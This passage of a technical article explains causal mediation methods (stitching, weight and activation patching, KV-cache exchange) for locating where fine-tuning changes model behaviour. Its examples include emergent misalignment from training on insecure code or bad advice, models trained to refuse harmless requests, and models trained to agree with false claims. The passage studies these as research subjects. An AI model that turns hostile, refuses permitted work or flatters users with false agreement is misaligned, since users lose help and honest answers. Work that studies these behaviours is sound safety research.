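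Datasets that move A and B in different proportions would help. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, the secure-code models served this purpose. When they fine-tuned the chat model on insecure code, it also moved a great deal along a second direction, which separates the chat model from its version before chat training. This direction's cosine with the overall shift was between −0.75 and −0.80, far larger in size than the persona direction's. But the model moved just as much along it with secure code, which produced almost no misalignment, so the direction does not seem to mediate the misalignment. The persona direction passed this check under LoRA, rising with insecure code and staying near zero with secure code, but an unmeasured feature with the same pattern would pass it too.

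A feature can also change because behaviour changed, rather than the other way round. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. They borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

Here s is how strongly an output shows a trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The first term is the change from producing different outputs, and the second is the change in the trait's score on the same outputs. In a simulation, a hidden "quality" made outputs more likely to earn a reward and to have a trait. The trait became more common during training, although the reward didn't depend on it.

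They then trained a small language model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 12. They updated only the layers after it, so training couldn't change these features on any fixed text. Still, over the 20 training steps, features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones generally became less active. This happened because the later layers had changed what the model wrote, and the features responded to the new text. Measuring a feature on each model's own answers could therefore make an effect of the changed behaviour look like its cause. Comparing the original and trained models on identical text avoids this mistake.

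### A regression with reasoning text as the mediator

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) carried out a formal mediation analysis of fine-tuning using only measurements. They studied code-switching, the mixing of languages within a model's written reasoning, so the mediator was text rather than an activation. They fine-tuned three reasoning models on six kinds of task in seven languages, producing 120 models, and collected 80,532 reasoning traces from these and the original models.

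The cause was the fine-tuning task, and the outcome was whether the final answer was correct. The mediator was a set of behaviours, including how often the model switched languages, which language dominated and whether the switches used words accurately. Lin and Jurgens fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from the task and the behaviours while giving each question and each language its own baseline. They used it to predict accuracy with the fine-tuning task applied but the behaviours kept as they were in the original model. In the terms used here, the difference between this prediction and the original model's predicted accuracy is the natural direct effect, and the rest of the change in predicted accuracy is the total indirect effect.

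Only the two translation tasks had an indirect effect that was clearly different from zero:

| Fine-tuning task | Total effect (points) | Direct effect (points) | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General translation into English | −0.08 [−1.08, 0.85] | −0.63 [−1.61, 0.21] | 0.56 [0.34, 0.80] |
| Translating reasoning questions into English | 0.08 [−0.91, 0.99] | −0.05 [−1.05, 0.84] | 0.14 [0.04, 0.25] |

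The brackets are 95% confidence intervals. For general translation, the indirect effect is positive although fine-tuning made no detectable difference to accuracy overall, so a share mediated would be meaningless. This effect is an average across models that differed widely. It was 2.22 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, −0.18 for Phi-4-reasoning and −0.14 for Qwen3-8B, whose interval includes zero.

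These figures can be read causally only if the mediator is as good as randomly assigned once the regression has accounted for the task, the model, the question and the language, which is doubtful. Training on translation may help a model understand a question in Swahili, and that understanding is likely to help it both switch languages more accurately and answer correctly. Code-switching could then be a sign of better understanding without contributing to the correct answer. The narrow interval around 0.56 doesn't account for this possibility.

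### What changes when both models can run

Lin and Jurgens did have one advantage over a medical trial. Every model answered the same questions, so they could observe the mediator for each question both with and without fine-tuning. They still used a regression to predict the outcome of the mixed case. When the mediator is an activation, researchers can produce that case directly:

1. Run the base model on a prompt and record the feature's value, M(0).
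2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and replace the feature's value with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and score the behaviour, which gives Y(1, M(0)).
4. Repeat for many prompts and average the scores.

This is patching between two sets of weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that patching between two prompts is also called "causal tracing" or "interchange intervention".

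Cross-world independence is no longer needed, because it was used to infer a combination that nobody could observe. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so nothing carries over from the first run to the second. Other features that training changed would confound a regression, but in step 2 they keep their fine-tuned values, as the definition of Y(1, M(0)) requires. Sampling answers still introduces random error, which more samples reduce.

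The mediation formula couldn't replace this experiment even with unlimited data. It requires every relevant mediator value to occur in each group of otherwise similar cases, a condition Nabi and Benkeser list as positivity. But for fixed weights and a fixed prompt, an activation has only one value. Without intervention, we never observe how the fine-tuned model would respond to that prompt with the feature at its base value. We could look at other prompts on which the feature has that value, but those prompts differ in other ways that affect the answer.

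The first remaining problem is that researchers may not be able to set the feature without side effects. Imai and colleagues' definitions assume that the outcome depends only on the mediator's value, not on how that value was produced. A patched activation may violate this if it disturbs other features or if the two models represent the same property differently. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers replaced part of a fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's value and compared the effect with that of other replacements. In Google's Gemma 3, the other replacements were also disruptive, which the paper attributes to how far the base and fine-tuned models had diverged. A change in behaviour after patching could therefore be partly due to damage from the replacement itself.

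### Training runs as the unit of replication

The second problem is variation between training runs. Patching gives the effects for one pair of models. A claim about what training on insecure code does in general needs several runs, because each run is a single instance of the cause. Testing more prompts makes the estimate for that pair more precise, but doesn't show what another run would have produced.

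Results can differ widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five such runs. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that the variance between training runs is roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. At that ratio, an error bar that included both would be about 1.7 times as wide.

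Internal measurements also vary between runs. In Drake and Eberstadt's first run with all weights updated, insecure code appeared to move the model 0.05 further from the persona direction than secure code did. Over four runs, the average difference was only 0.008, with a spread of 0.032. By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tune five times and found the results varied little compared with the effects it studied, which were typically between 0.3 and 0.6. But emergent misalignment often changes behaviour by only a few percentage points, so ordinary variation between runs could be as large as the effect.

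Few of these studies include variation between training runs in their margins of error. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once. Lin and Jurgens calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test questions while keeping the same 120 fine-tuned models. In a patching study, researchers should train several models with different seeds, calculate the total and indirect effects for each, and report how much the effects vary.

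## Splitting the training change into two parts

Patching produces the mixed combinations directly, but only if a researcher can change the feature without disturbing anything else. Robins and colleagues define direct and indirect effects without requiring anyone to set the mediator. They split the cause into one component that acts only on the mediator and another that affects the outcome only by other routes. Statisticians call the effects of switching each component separately "separable effects".

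### Nicotine and the rest of the cigarette

Smoking may cause heart attacks both by raising blood pressure and in other ways. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial that compared smokers with people who gave up, and suppose that nicotine-free cigarettes are about to go on sale. They split smoking into nicotine, N, and everything else in the smoke, O. Everyone in the trial was exposed to both components or neither. A smoker of the new cigarettes would be exposed only to O, so n = 0 and o = 1.

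The split gives the natural effects under two isolation conditions:

- Nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure.
- The other substances in smoke do not affect blood pressure.

If both hold for every person, someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes has the blood pressure of a non-smoker and is otherwise affected like any smoker, so

Y(n = 0, o = 1) = Y(1, M(0)).

We cannot observe the right-hand side in an ordinary trial, but the left-hand side is the outcome for a person who smokes a particular kind of cigarette. If blood pressure and heart attacks have no hidden common cause, we can use the mediation formula to predict the average of this outcome from the existing trial. A later trial with nicotine-free cigarettes could show that this prediction is wrong.

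A real component can also give the right answer where the mediation formula fails. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in which participants can visit a clinic that treats one of the drug's side effects. People outside the trial can't use the clinic and choose whether to buy the drug. The cause is being in the trial, the mediator is taking ivermectin and the outcome is eyesight. Cross-world independence fails because people who are keen on treatment would buy the drug outside the trial and would use the clinic inside it. But opening the clinic to people outside the trial would produce Y(1, M(0)) directly, provided they chose whether to take the drug before hearing about the clinic.

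The components must be variables that someone could actually assign. Defining two variables that both equal the original cause and calling them its parts provides no evidence about separate pathways.

Chen and Lin (2025) raise a further difficulty in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*. The separable indirect effect equals what is here called the total indirect effect if the isolation conditions hold for every individual, but a trial can check only whether they hold on average. When they hold only on average, the separable indirect effect can be non-zero even though the mediator transmits nothing in any individual.

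### The recanting witness

The split also fails if the cause affects some third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In Chen and Lin's example, the cause is good prenatal care, the mediator is pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) and the outcome is premature birth. Good care makes mothers smoke less. Smoking seems to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but directly raises the risk of premature birth. Smoking therefore lies on one path from care to premature birth that passes through pre-eclampsia and on another that bypasses it.

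Let L stand for smoking. The mixed combination in which a mother receives good care but has the pre-eclampsia status she would have had without it is

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))).

Smoking appears twice in this expression, once at its value with good care and once at its value without it. Such a variable is called a "recanting witness", after a witness who gives one account in court and then retracts it.

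Dividing care into two components cannot produce this combination. If only the component that acts on pre-eclampsia affects smoking, then withholding it leaves smoking at L(0) on both paths. If only the other component affects smoking, then smoking stays at L(1) on both paths. If both components affect smoking, then withholding one of them may give smoking a value that is neither L(0) nor L(1).

The first two cases still define effects that researchers can estimate, but Chen and Lin object that estimating them answers a different question from the original one about pre-eclampsia. Further trials don't solve the problem either. In the ivermectin example, assigning the clinic separately gets around a hidden common cause, but Robins and colleagues note that this would not have worked if there had been a recanting witness.

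Transformers contain many potential recanting witnesses. For example, a feature computed at layer 5 may affect both the candidate mediator at layer 10 and, directly through the residual stream, layer 20. Patching can handle this because it replaces only the mediator and leaves the layer-5 feature at its fine-tuned value everywhere else. Splitting the cause works only if the mediator includes everything that the earlier layers pass on.

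### Splitting a model by depth

Researchers can actually split fine-tuning this way, because they can combine the weights of the two models as they like. Suppose the mediator is the whole residual stream after layer l, at every token position. The training change then splits into the change in the weights up to layer l, including the token embeddings, and the change in the weights above it.

For a fixed prompt, both isolation conditions then hold by construction. The lower weights affect the output only through the residual stream leaving layer l, because the upper layers receive nothing else. The upper weights cannot affect that stream, because the model computes the stream before using those weights. There is no recanting witness, since nothing from the lower layers can bypass the mediator.

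Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. To relate it to patching, let F₀(x) and F₁(x) be the residual streams that the lower layers of the base and fine-tuned models compute from a prompt x, and let G₀ and G₁ be the functions that their upper layers apply to a residual stream.

A stitched model with fine-tuned lower layers and base upper layers computes G₀(F₁(x)). Patching the base model after layer l gives the same result, because it replaces F₀(x) with the fine-tuned model's F₁(x) at every position and the remaining base layers then apply G₀.

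Both procedures produce Y(0, M(1)), and the opposite stitch, G₁(F₀(x)), produces Y(1, M(0)). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that stitching and patching are equivalent and therefore does not count their results as independent evidence.

The equivalence requires replacing the stream at every position, because attention in the upper layers also uses earlier positions. For the same reason, the upper layers must recompute their attention from the new stream instead of reusing stored values from the base model's run.

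Generating text complicates the split, because the upper weights influence which tokens the model chooses, and those tokens then affect the mediator at later positions. Studies can avoid this by scoring only the next token after a fixed text.

A whole-stream mediator cannot identify which feature matters. If l is the last layer, nearly all of the effect passes through the mediator automatically. The change in the effects as the boundary moves is informative because it indicates how deep in the model the responsible weights lie.

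### Why a single direction cannot be split off

Suppose the mediator is only one direction v in the residual stream h, with strength m = v·h. Because the stream is a running sum,

m = v·e + v·c₁ + v·c₂ + …,

where e is the token embedding and cₖ is the contribution of the k-th attention or MLP block. Any of these blocks may affect m. Each contribution also depends on the block's input, and therefore on the weights of earlier blocks.

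Swapping in one block's fine-tuned weights changes m, but it generally also changes the stream in thousands of other directions, so those weights affect the outcome by routes other than m. The weights that aren't swapped usually affect m too. Both isolation conditions therefore fail, and no subset of the weights controls the direction alone.

Dividing the weight update more finely doesn't solve this. A researcher could split the update to a block's output matrix into a part that writes along v and a part that writes in other directions. But how much the matrix writes along v still depends on its input, which other weights determine. Blocks between that matrix and layer l can also respond to the change along v by writing in other directions. To change only one direction at layer l, a researcher has to patch the activation itself.

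### Eight early layers in Apertus

Laubrock used stitching to study how fine-tuning changes a model's judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The score for each text was the log-probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). The outcome was d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well these scores separate the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 · z(A).

Here A is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an A of 76% gives a d′ of 1. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to score as more AI-like than AI texts.

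Across six model families, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The activations still contained the information needed to tell AI-written textbook summaries from human-written ones, since probes on them separated the two almost perfectly.

The stitching experiments used the two model families that had intermediate versions and a clear change to locate. One was Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. On 238 textbook summaries, its d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model, d′ was 0.59 (interval 0.41 to 0.80). With the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50 (−0.74 to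 −0.25).

Laubrock also tested Apertus on short chat messages and on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the model had to judge true or false. Fine-tuning made the model much better at judging the negated statements. The table gives d′ for all four combinations with the boundary after layer 8. The last two columns are differences between these values, with the residual stream at that boundary as the mediator.

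| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned lower, base upper | Base lower, fine-tuned upper | Fine-tuned model | Natural indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook summaries | 0.43 | −0.50 | 0.59 | −0.04 | −0.93 | −0.63 |
| Short chats | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.08 | −0.46 |
| Negated statements | −0.87 | 1.21 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 2.08 | 0.00 |

On the textbook summaries, both indirect effects are larger in magnitude than the total effect of −0.47, so the early layers account for more than the whole loss. The natural direct effect is +0.16 but could easily be zero, because the interval around 0.59 includes the base model's 0.43.

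In the chats, however, restoring the base model's early layers undid almost all of the loss, but putting the fine-tuned early layers into the base model caused hardly any. The early changes were necessary but not sufficient for the loss, which appeared in full only when the first 16 layers were fine-tuned.

On the negated statements, the fine-tuned early layers produced part of the improvement by themselves, but replacing them with base layers did not measurably reduce it. A small reduction would not have shown up, because 4.15 is the highest d′ this test can register. With the boundary after layer 12, the fine-tuned lower layers produced the full improvement, and replacing them with base layers removed most of it. The responsible weights therefore lie deeper for this task than for the textbook summaries, although the model and the training are the same.

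Some stitched models behaved unlike either parent. The one that scored −0.50 on the textbook summaries did worse than the fully fine-tuned model. It gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 39%, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the fine-tuned one. With only the first layer fine-tuned, d′ rose to 0.73, higher than in either parent. Six of the 18 Apertus combinations fell reliably outside the range between their parents.

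These combinations still satisfy the definition of the natural indirect effect exactly, but part of the effect may come from a mismatch between the stitched model's two halves that neither parent has. In a control task on factual statements, which fine-tuning had barely affected, the stitched models stayed within 0.02 of their parents' range. Laubrock notes that this control is imperfect because the models were far above chance on it, and that small disturbances can more easily reorder texts when a model is near chance.

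The other family was OLMo 2, another open model with 32 layers, which went from −0.12 to −0.50 on the same summaries. Its first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the deficit in the base model (−0.48), and the first 16 base layers were enough to remove it from the fine-tuned model (−0.01). So the early location on this task is not unique to Apertus.

### How far late layers depend on early ones

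The interaction between the two halves is the main subject of Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. Zhou let the base and fine-tuned models continue the same text until they first disagreed about the next token. The outcome was the score, or logit, of the fine-tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's choice. Zhou then measured how much this difference changed when the late layers were swapped, first on the base model's residual stream and then on the fine-tuned model's:

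after the base stream: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

after the fine-tuned stream: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)).

These are the natural direct effect and the total direct effect. The interaction is the total direct effect minus the natural direct effect. If the interaction is positive, the fine-tuned late layers shift the output further toward the fine-tuned model's choice when the early layers are fine-tuned too.

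In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the fine-tuned late layers added an average of 0.76 logits after the base stream and 2.44 after the fine-tuned stream. The difference between these effects, the interaction, averaged 1.68 logits (interval 1.60 to 1.76) and was positive in every pair. More than two thirds of the late layers' effect in the fine-tuned model therefore depended on the changes in earlier layers. Swapping in the fine-tuned late layers also made the fine-tuned model's choice the top-ranked token more often after the fine-tuned stream (51% of cases) than after the base stream (22%).

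These tests placed the boundary about 60% of the way through each model. The interaction remained positive at every boundary from 40% depth to the final block, though it shrank to 0.34 there.

Interactions varied widely even among models fine-tuned from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Fine-tuned model | Interaction in logits (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 (−0.67 to −0.41) |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 (0.42 to 0.50) |
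| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 (1.27 to 1.51) |
| Llama Instruct | 1.57 (1.45 to 1.69) |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 (1.56 to 1.74) |
| Tulu, after preference training | 1.73 (1.64 to 1.83) |
| Tulu, final version | 2.20 (2.09 to 2.32) |

The late layers can have a large effect even when the interaction is small. On maths prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's stream and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own stream. The changes that maths training made to the late layers therefore work about equally well on either model's early computation.

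The released models differ in data, methods and training history, so the table cannot show what causes the variation. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment, using LoRA to fine-tune the same base model twice on identical answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. Zhou specified the format in ordinary English for one fine-tune and with an invented code such as "DAX" for the other. Nearly all answers from both models followed the requested format.

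The invented codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B (3.07 to 9.47) and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B (2.11 to 6.70), and the interaction increased in all six pairs of training runs. One explanation Zhou offers is that the base model's early layers already process the English instruction usefully, whereas the model has to learn what the code means. Two models can thus give the same answers even though their effects divide very differently into direct, indirect and interaction parts.

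Two of the three Llama runs with invented codes still had negative interactions, so the experiment supports the claim that the interaction shifts, but not that it always has a particular sign. Zhou also had to change the comparison token after the first analysis, because the token originally chosen was rarely the same for both fine-tunes. Scoring the target token alone gave smaller increases, of 2.15 and 4.13 logits.

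The effect is unusually strong at the first disagreement. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction in the instruction-tuned pairs was 56% as large. The figures for the first disagreement therefore do not describe an average token, and they may not carry over to measures such as the share of misaligned answers.

### Swapping the weights of heads and neurons

Stitching narrows the search to a range of layers. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible weights within layers by copying the fine-tuned weights of single attention heads or MLP neurons into the base model. They compared this with ordinary activation patching of the same components.

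The two procedures answer different questions. Suppose a component with weights θ turns an input u into an output f(θ, u), where 0 and 1 again mark base and fine-tuned values:

| Procedure | Output of the component |
|---|---|
| Base model | f(θ₀, u₀) |
| Weight patching | f(θ₁, u₀) |
| Activation patching | f(θ₁, u₁) |

Activation patching also carries over the effects of earlier parts of the fine-tuned model, because they determine u₁. If fine-tuning left a component's own weights unchanged, weight patching has no effect, but activation patching may have a large one because the component passes on changes from earlier in the model.

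Sun and colleagues studied instructions such as answering in capital letters. They first found a direction that represented the instruction, by comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with and without it. They then scored each component by how far it closed the gap between the two models:

score = average of [S(patched base) − S(base)] / [S(fine-tuned) − S(base)],

where S is the similarity between the model's activation and the instruction direction. The outcome of this test is thus an internal representation, so the scores show which weights strengthen the direction and leave open how much of the behaviour the direction mediates.

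In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching for the capital-letters task highlighted attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching highlighted neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model helped little. Disabling the early neurons also reduced performance, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour than restoring the heads did. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons are a likely source of the change and that the heads collect and pass on their output.

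To test this, they traced which neurons' weight changes most affected the input to each of the 20 top heads. For capital letters, on average about half of the traced neurons were also found by weight patching. Across all six tasks, the share was 35%. This supports the proposed route, but much of what reaches the heads evidently comes from elsewhere.

The selection of tasks and neurons limits these findings. Sun and colleagues kept only the six tasks where they could find a reliable instruction direction. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours even for the 3-billion-parameter model, so they generally screened neurons with a gradient-based approximation that took six seconds. The approximation's top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact ranking by 80% in that model, but by only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter one.

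A split into separable effects requires one part of the training change to affect behaviour only through the neuron's output, and the other part not to affect that output. Changes to the neuron's own weights meet the first requirement, but changes to other weights violate the second because they affect the neuron's input, and therefore its output. Weight patching therefore measures the effect of one part of the training change. This effect can differ greatly from the indirect effect through the neuron's activation.

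## Exchanging internal states between base and fine-tuned models

Unlike swapping weights, patching can change the residual stream along a single direction. Patching a feature's value from the fine-tuned model into the base model gives Y(0, M(1)), and patching its value from the base model into the fine-tuned model gives Y(1, M(0)).

### The exchange step by step

1. Find the candidate feature on one set of prompts and keep other prompts for the test. Decide in advance how to measure the behaviour.
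2. Run both models on each test prompt and record their activations at the chosen layer and token positions.
3. Run the base model again, but replace the feature's value with the one from the fine-tuned model. Let the later layers continue from the edited activation and measure the behaviour.
4. Do the same in the other direction, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with controls. Copying a model's own activation back into it should change nothing. Exchanging a random subspace with the same number of dimensions shows whether any exchange would have had the same effect.
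6. Calculate the effects, with error bars that reflect the variation between prompts.

Let h be the activation in the model that receives the patch, and h′ the other model's activation at the same layer and position on the same prompt. The edited activation is

h + P(h′ − h),

where P projects onto the candidate feature. For a single direction v of length 1, P(h′ − h) equals (v·h′ − v·h)v. The edit therefore gives the feature the other model's strength and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if h = (3, 1), h′ = (5, 4) and v = (1, 0), the edited activation is (5, 1). For a feature with several dimensions, P = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another.

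Each of the four runs fills one cell:

| Weights | Feature | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | unchanged | Y(0, M(0)) |
| Base | fine-tuned value | Y(0, M(1)) |
| Fine-tuned | base value | Y(1, M(0)) |
| Fine-tuned | unchanged | Y(1, M(1)) |

The second row minus the first is the natural indirect effect, and the fourth minus the third is the total indirect effect.

The result of an exchange depends heavily on the number of dimensions in P. If P covers the whole space, the formula returns h′, and exchanging it at every position is the same as whole-layer stitching. A large enough subspace will therefore always carry whatever the whole layer carries, whether or not the subspace corresponds to a meaningful feature.

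Random subspaces are a weaker control than they appear because exchanging them hardly changes the activation. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average only k/d of the squared length of h′ − h, which is 0.4% for 16 dimensions out of 4,096. The control therefore cannot rule out that a change as large as the real one, but in some other direction, would have altered behaviour just as much. A stricter control would scale the random change up to the length of the real one.

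The error bars should treat the prompt as the unit, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If a researcher samples 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are only about as informative as 95 independent ones. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the prompts, with all their answers, and recalculates the effects. All four cells should use the same sample each time, since the effects are differences between results on the same prompts.

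### From edited prompts to pairs of models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of analysis for language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They prompted GPT-2 with text such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The cause was a change in the prompt, from "nurse" to "man", and the mediators were neurons and attention heads. To measure a natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the mediator to the value it has with "man".

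Vig and colleagues also found that testing mediators one at a time can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, measured as the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she", but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect. The heads' natural direct and indirect effects also added up to nearly the total effect, which they explain by a near absence of interaction. That result concerns one kind of prompt edit, and the stitching experiments showed large interactions in many fine-tuned models.

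Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) applied patching to pairs of models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* and called the method cross-model activation patching. Their prompts described seven objects in seven labelled boxes, then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered 66% correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%. The researchers had already identified groups of attention heads that work in sequence on this task. Some groups locate the right object, others pass on its position, and the last group retrieves the object.

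Patching the final group's outputs from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level, so the natural indirect effect through these heads was about equal to the total effect of 16 percentage points. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. These two effects overlap because the position information feeds into the final group, so the shares of the total effect for mediators on the same path can add up to more than 100%. The experiment only patched outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement the fine-tuned models would lose without these changes.

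### Which text the base value comes from

Both studies scored a short, fixed continuation. Measuring misalignment usually requires a full answer, which makes M(0), the feature's base value, ambiguous because the two models process different texts once their answers diverge. M(0) could be the feature's value while the base model generates its own answer, or its value when the base model processes the text the patched model has generated so far.

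The choice of text can change the result. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model open its answer with a threat, by a route that bypasses a villain feature, and suppose this feature is strongly active in any model that has just read a threat. If the feature's base value comes from the shared text, it is also high, so the exchange changes little, the rest of the answer stays hostile, and the effect counts as direct. If the value comes from the base model's own polite answer, the exchange weakens the feature. The rest of the answer may then become polite, and part of the same effect would count as indirect.

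Values from the base model's own answer are closer to the original definition, because fine-tuning has not influenced them. But the tenth token of one answer has no natural counterpart in a different answer, so it is unclear which value to copy. Values on the shared text avoid this problem, but fine-tuning has influenced that text, which makes it a recanting witness. The shared-text version shows only whether fine-tuning changed how the model computes the feature from a given text, and how much that change matters.

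To keep the text the same for both models during free generation, researchers run the models in step. Both models read the same tokens. One supplies the feature's value, and the other uses that value to choose the next token, which the researchers append to both inputs. This requires running two models for every token, but it measures the answers that the patched model writes.

Researchers can instead give both models a fixed answer and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. This takes less compute and keeps generated text from affecting later predictions, but it doesn't show what the patched model would write. The result also depends on which answer the researchers choose. If fine-tuning taught a model to reply in German, and the fixed answer is in German, the base model will probably also predict more German after the first few words. Researchers can then learn little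 from most of the later tokens about why the answer was in German in the first place.

Exchanging the feature only at prompt positions avoids the ambiguity, because both models receive the same prompt, but this misses any changes in the feature that arise while the model generates text.

### Exchanging the cache

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) used all three approaches to study whether fine-tuned behaviour arises while a model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer. The mediator was the key-value cache. For every token, each attention layer computes a "key", which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a "value", which is the information they receive from it. The model stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones internally only through these keys and values.

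The researchers exchanged the cache at three levels:

- **All prompt tokens except the last.** The receiving model processes the last prompt token and the answer itself.
- **The whole prompt.** Both models process the last prompt token. The receiving model chooses the first token of the answer, and the other model supplies the cache entry for the last prompt token.
- **Prompt and answer.** The two models run in step throughout. The receiving model chooses every token, and the other supplies the cache entries.

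The first level resembles stitching, except that it divides the computation between token positions instead of layers. It separates the pathways just as cleanly, but the mediator is everything the model stores about those tokens, far more than one feature.

Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 12 tasks using LoRA:

| Type | What the model learned |
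|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German; writing without capital letters; refusing harmless requests; showing its reasoning when told to give only the answer |
| Dispositions | Broad misalignment, from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice; agreeing with false claims |
| Capabilities | Turning shipping notes into JSON records; turning requests into labelled trees; writing Georgian words phonetically; doing the same for Hungarian |

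They tested each task on 43 to 150 prompts, sampled 20 answers per prompt and calculated error bars with a bootstrap over prompts.

Conventions mostly moved with the cache. The base models adopted them when given the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned models lost them when given the base cache. Writing without capitals was a partial exception, since Qwen2.5 with the fine-tuned cache omitted them in only about 48% of answers. Dispositions also moved substantially, but the last prompt token made a large difference to them. Capabilities mostly depended on the weights that generate the answer. With the fine-tuned cache, the base models still could not produce the JSON records or labelled trees, and they could only partly write words phonetically.

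That last result applies to ordinary fine-tuning and does not show a limit on what a cache can contain. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which a frozen model given specially trained caches did as well on reasoning tasks as a fine-tuned model.

They classify the results by two questions: whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model, and whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache. The first corresponds to the natural indirect effect and the second to the total indirect effect:

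| | Large total indirect effect ("relied upon") | Small total indirect effect ("not relied upon") |
|---|---|---|
| **Large natural indirect effect ("sufficient")** | German, no capitals, refusal, misalignment, agreeing with false claims; showing reasoning in the Qwen models | Showing reasoning in Llama |
| **Small natural indirect effect ("insufficient")** | Misalignment in the Qwen models when the exchange omits the last prompt token | JSON records, labelled trees, Georgian and Hungarian |

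The interaction is negative in the top right cell, where either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights that generate the answer can produce the behaviour alone. It is positive in the bottom left, where both are required. In the other two cells, the two indirect effects are roughly similar, so a single figure for the share mediated is less misleading.

The table simplifies the misalignment results. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, up from 0%. The base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, so the natural indirect effect was two thirds of the total effect. In the other direction, giving LoRA-trained models the base model's cache for the prompt alone reduced their misalignment to 0%, so the total indirect effect was about as large as the total effect.

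Patching generally left the answers coherent, except when the fine-tuned models had to produce labelled trees with the base model's cache for both prompt and answer. In that case, between 17% and 41% of their answers broke down into repetition. Much of that loss could be damage from the patch, a problem that a later section examines.

### A few influential positions

To find out which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle exchanged the cache for the first k tokens and gradually increased k. They used fixed answers written by the model that supplied the cache, and scored the patched model's next-token probabilities by

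s(k) = D_base / (D_base + D_fine-tuned).

D_base is the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the patched model's probabilities to the base model's, and D_fine-tuned is the average distance to the fine-tuned model's. The score is 0 if the patched model matches the base model and 1 if it matches the fine-tuned one. The score does not measure the share of the behaviour change that the patched state mediates, because a patch that pushes the model away from both models also changes the score.

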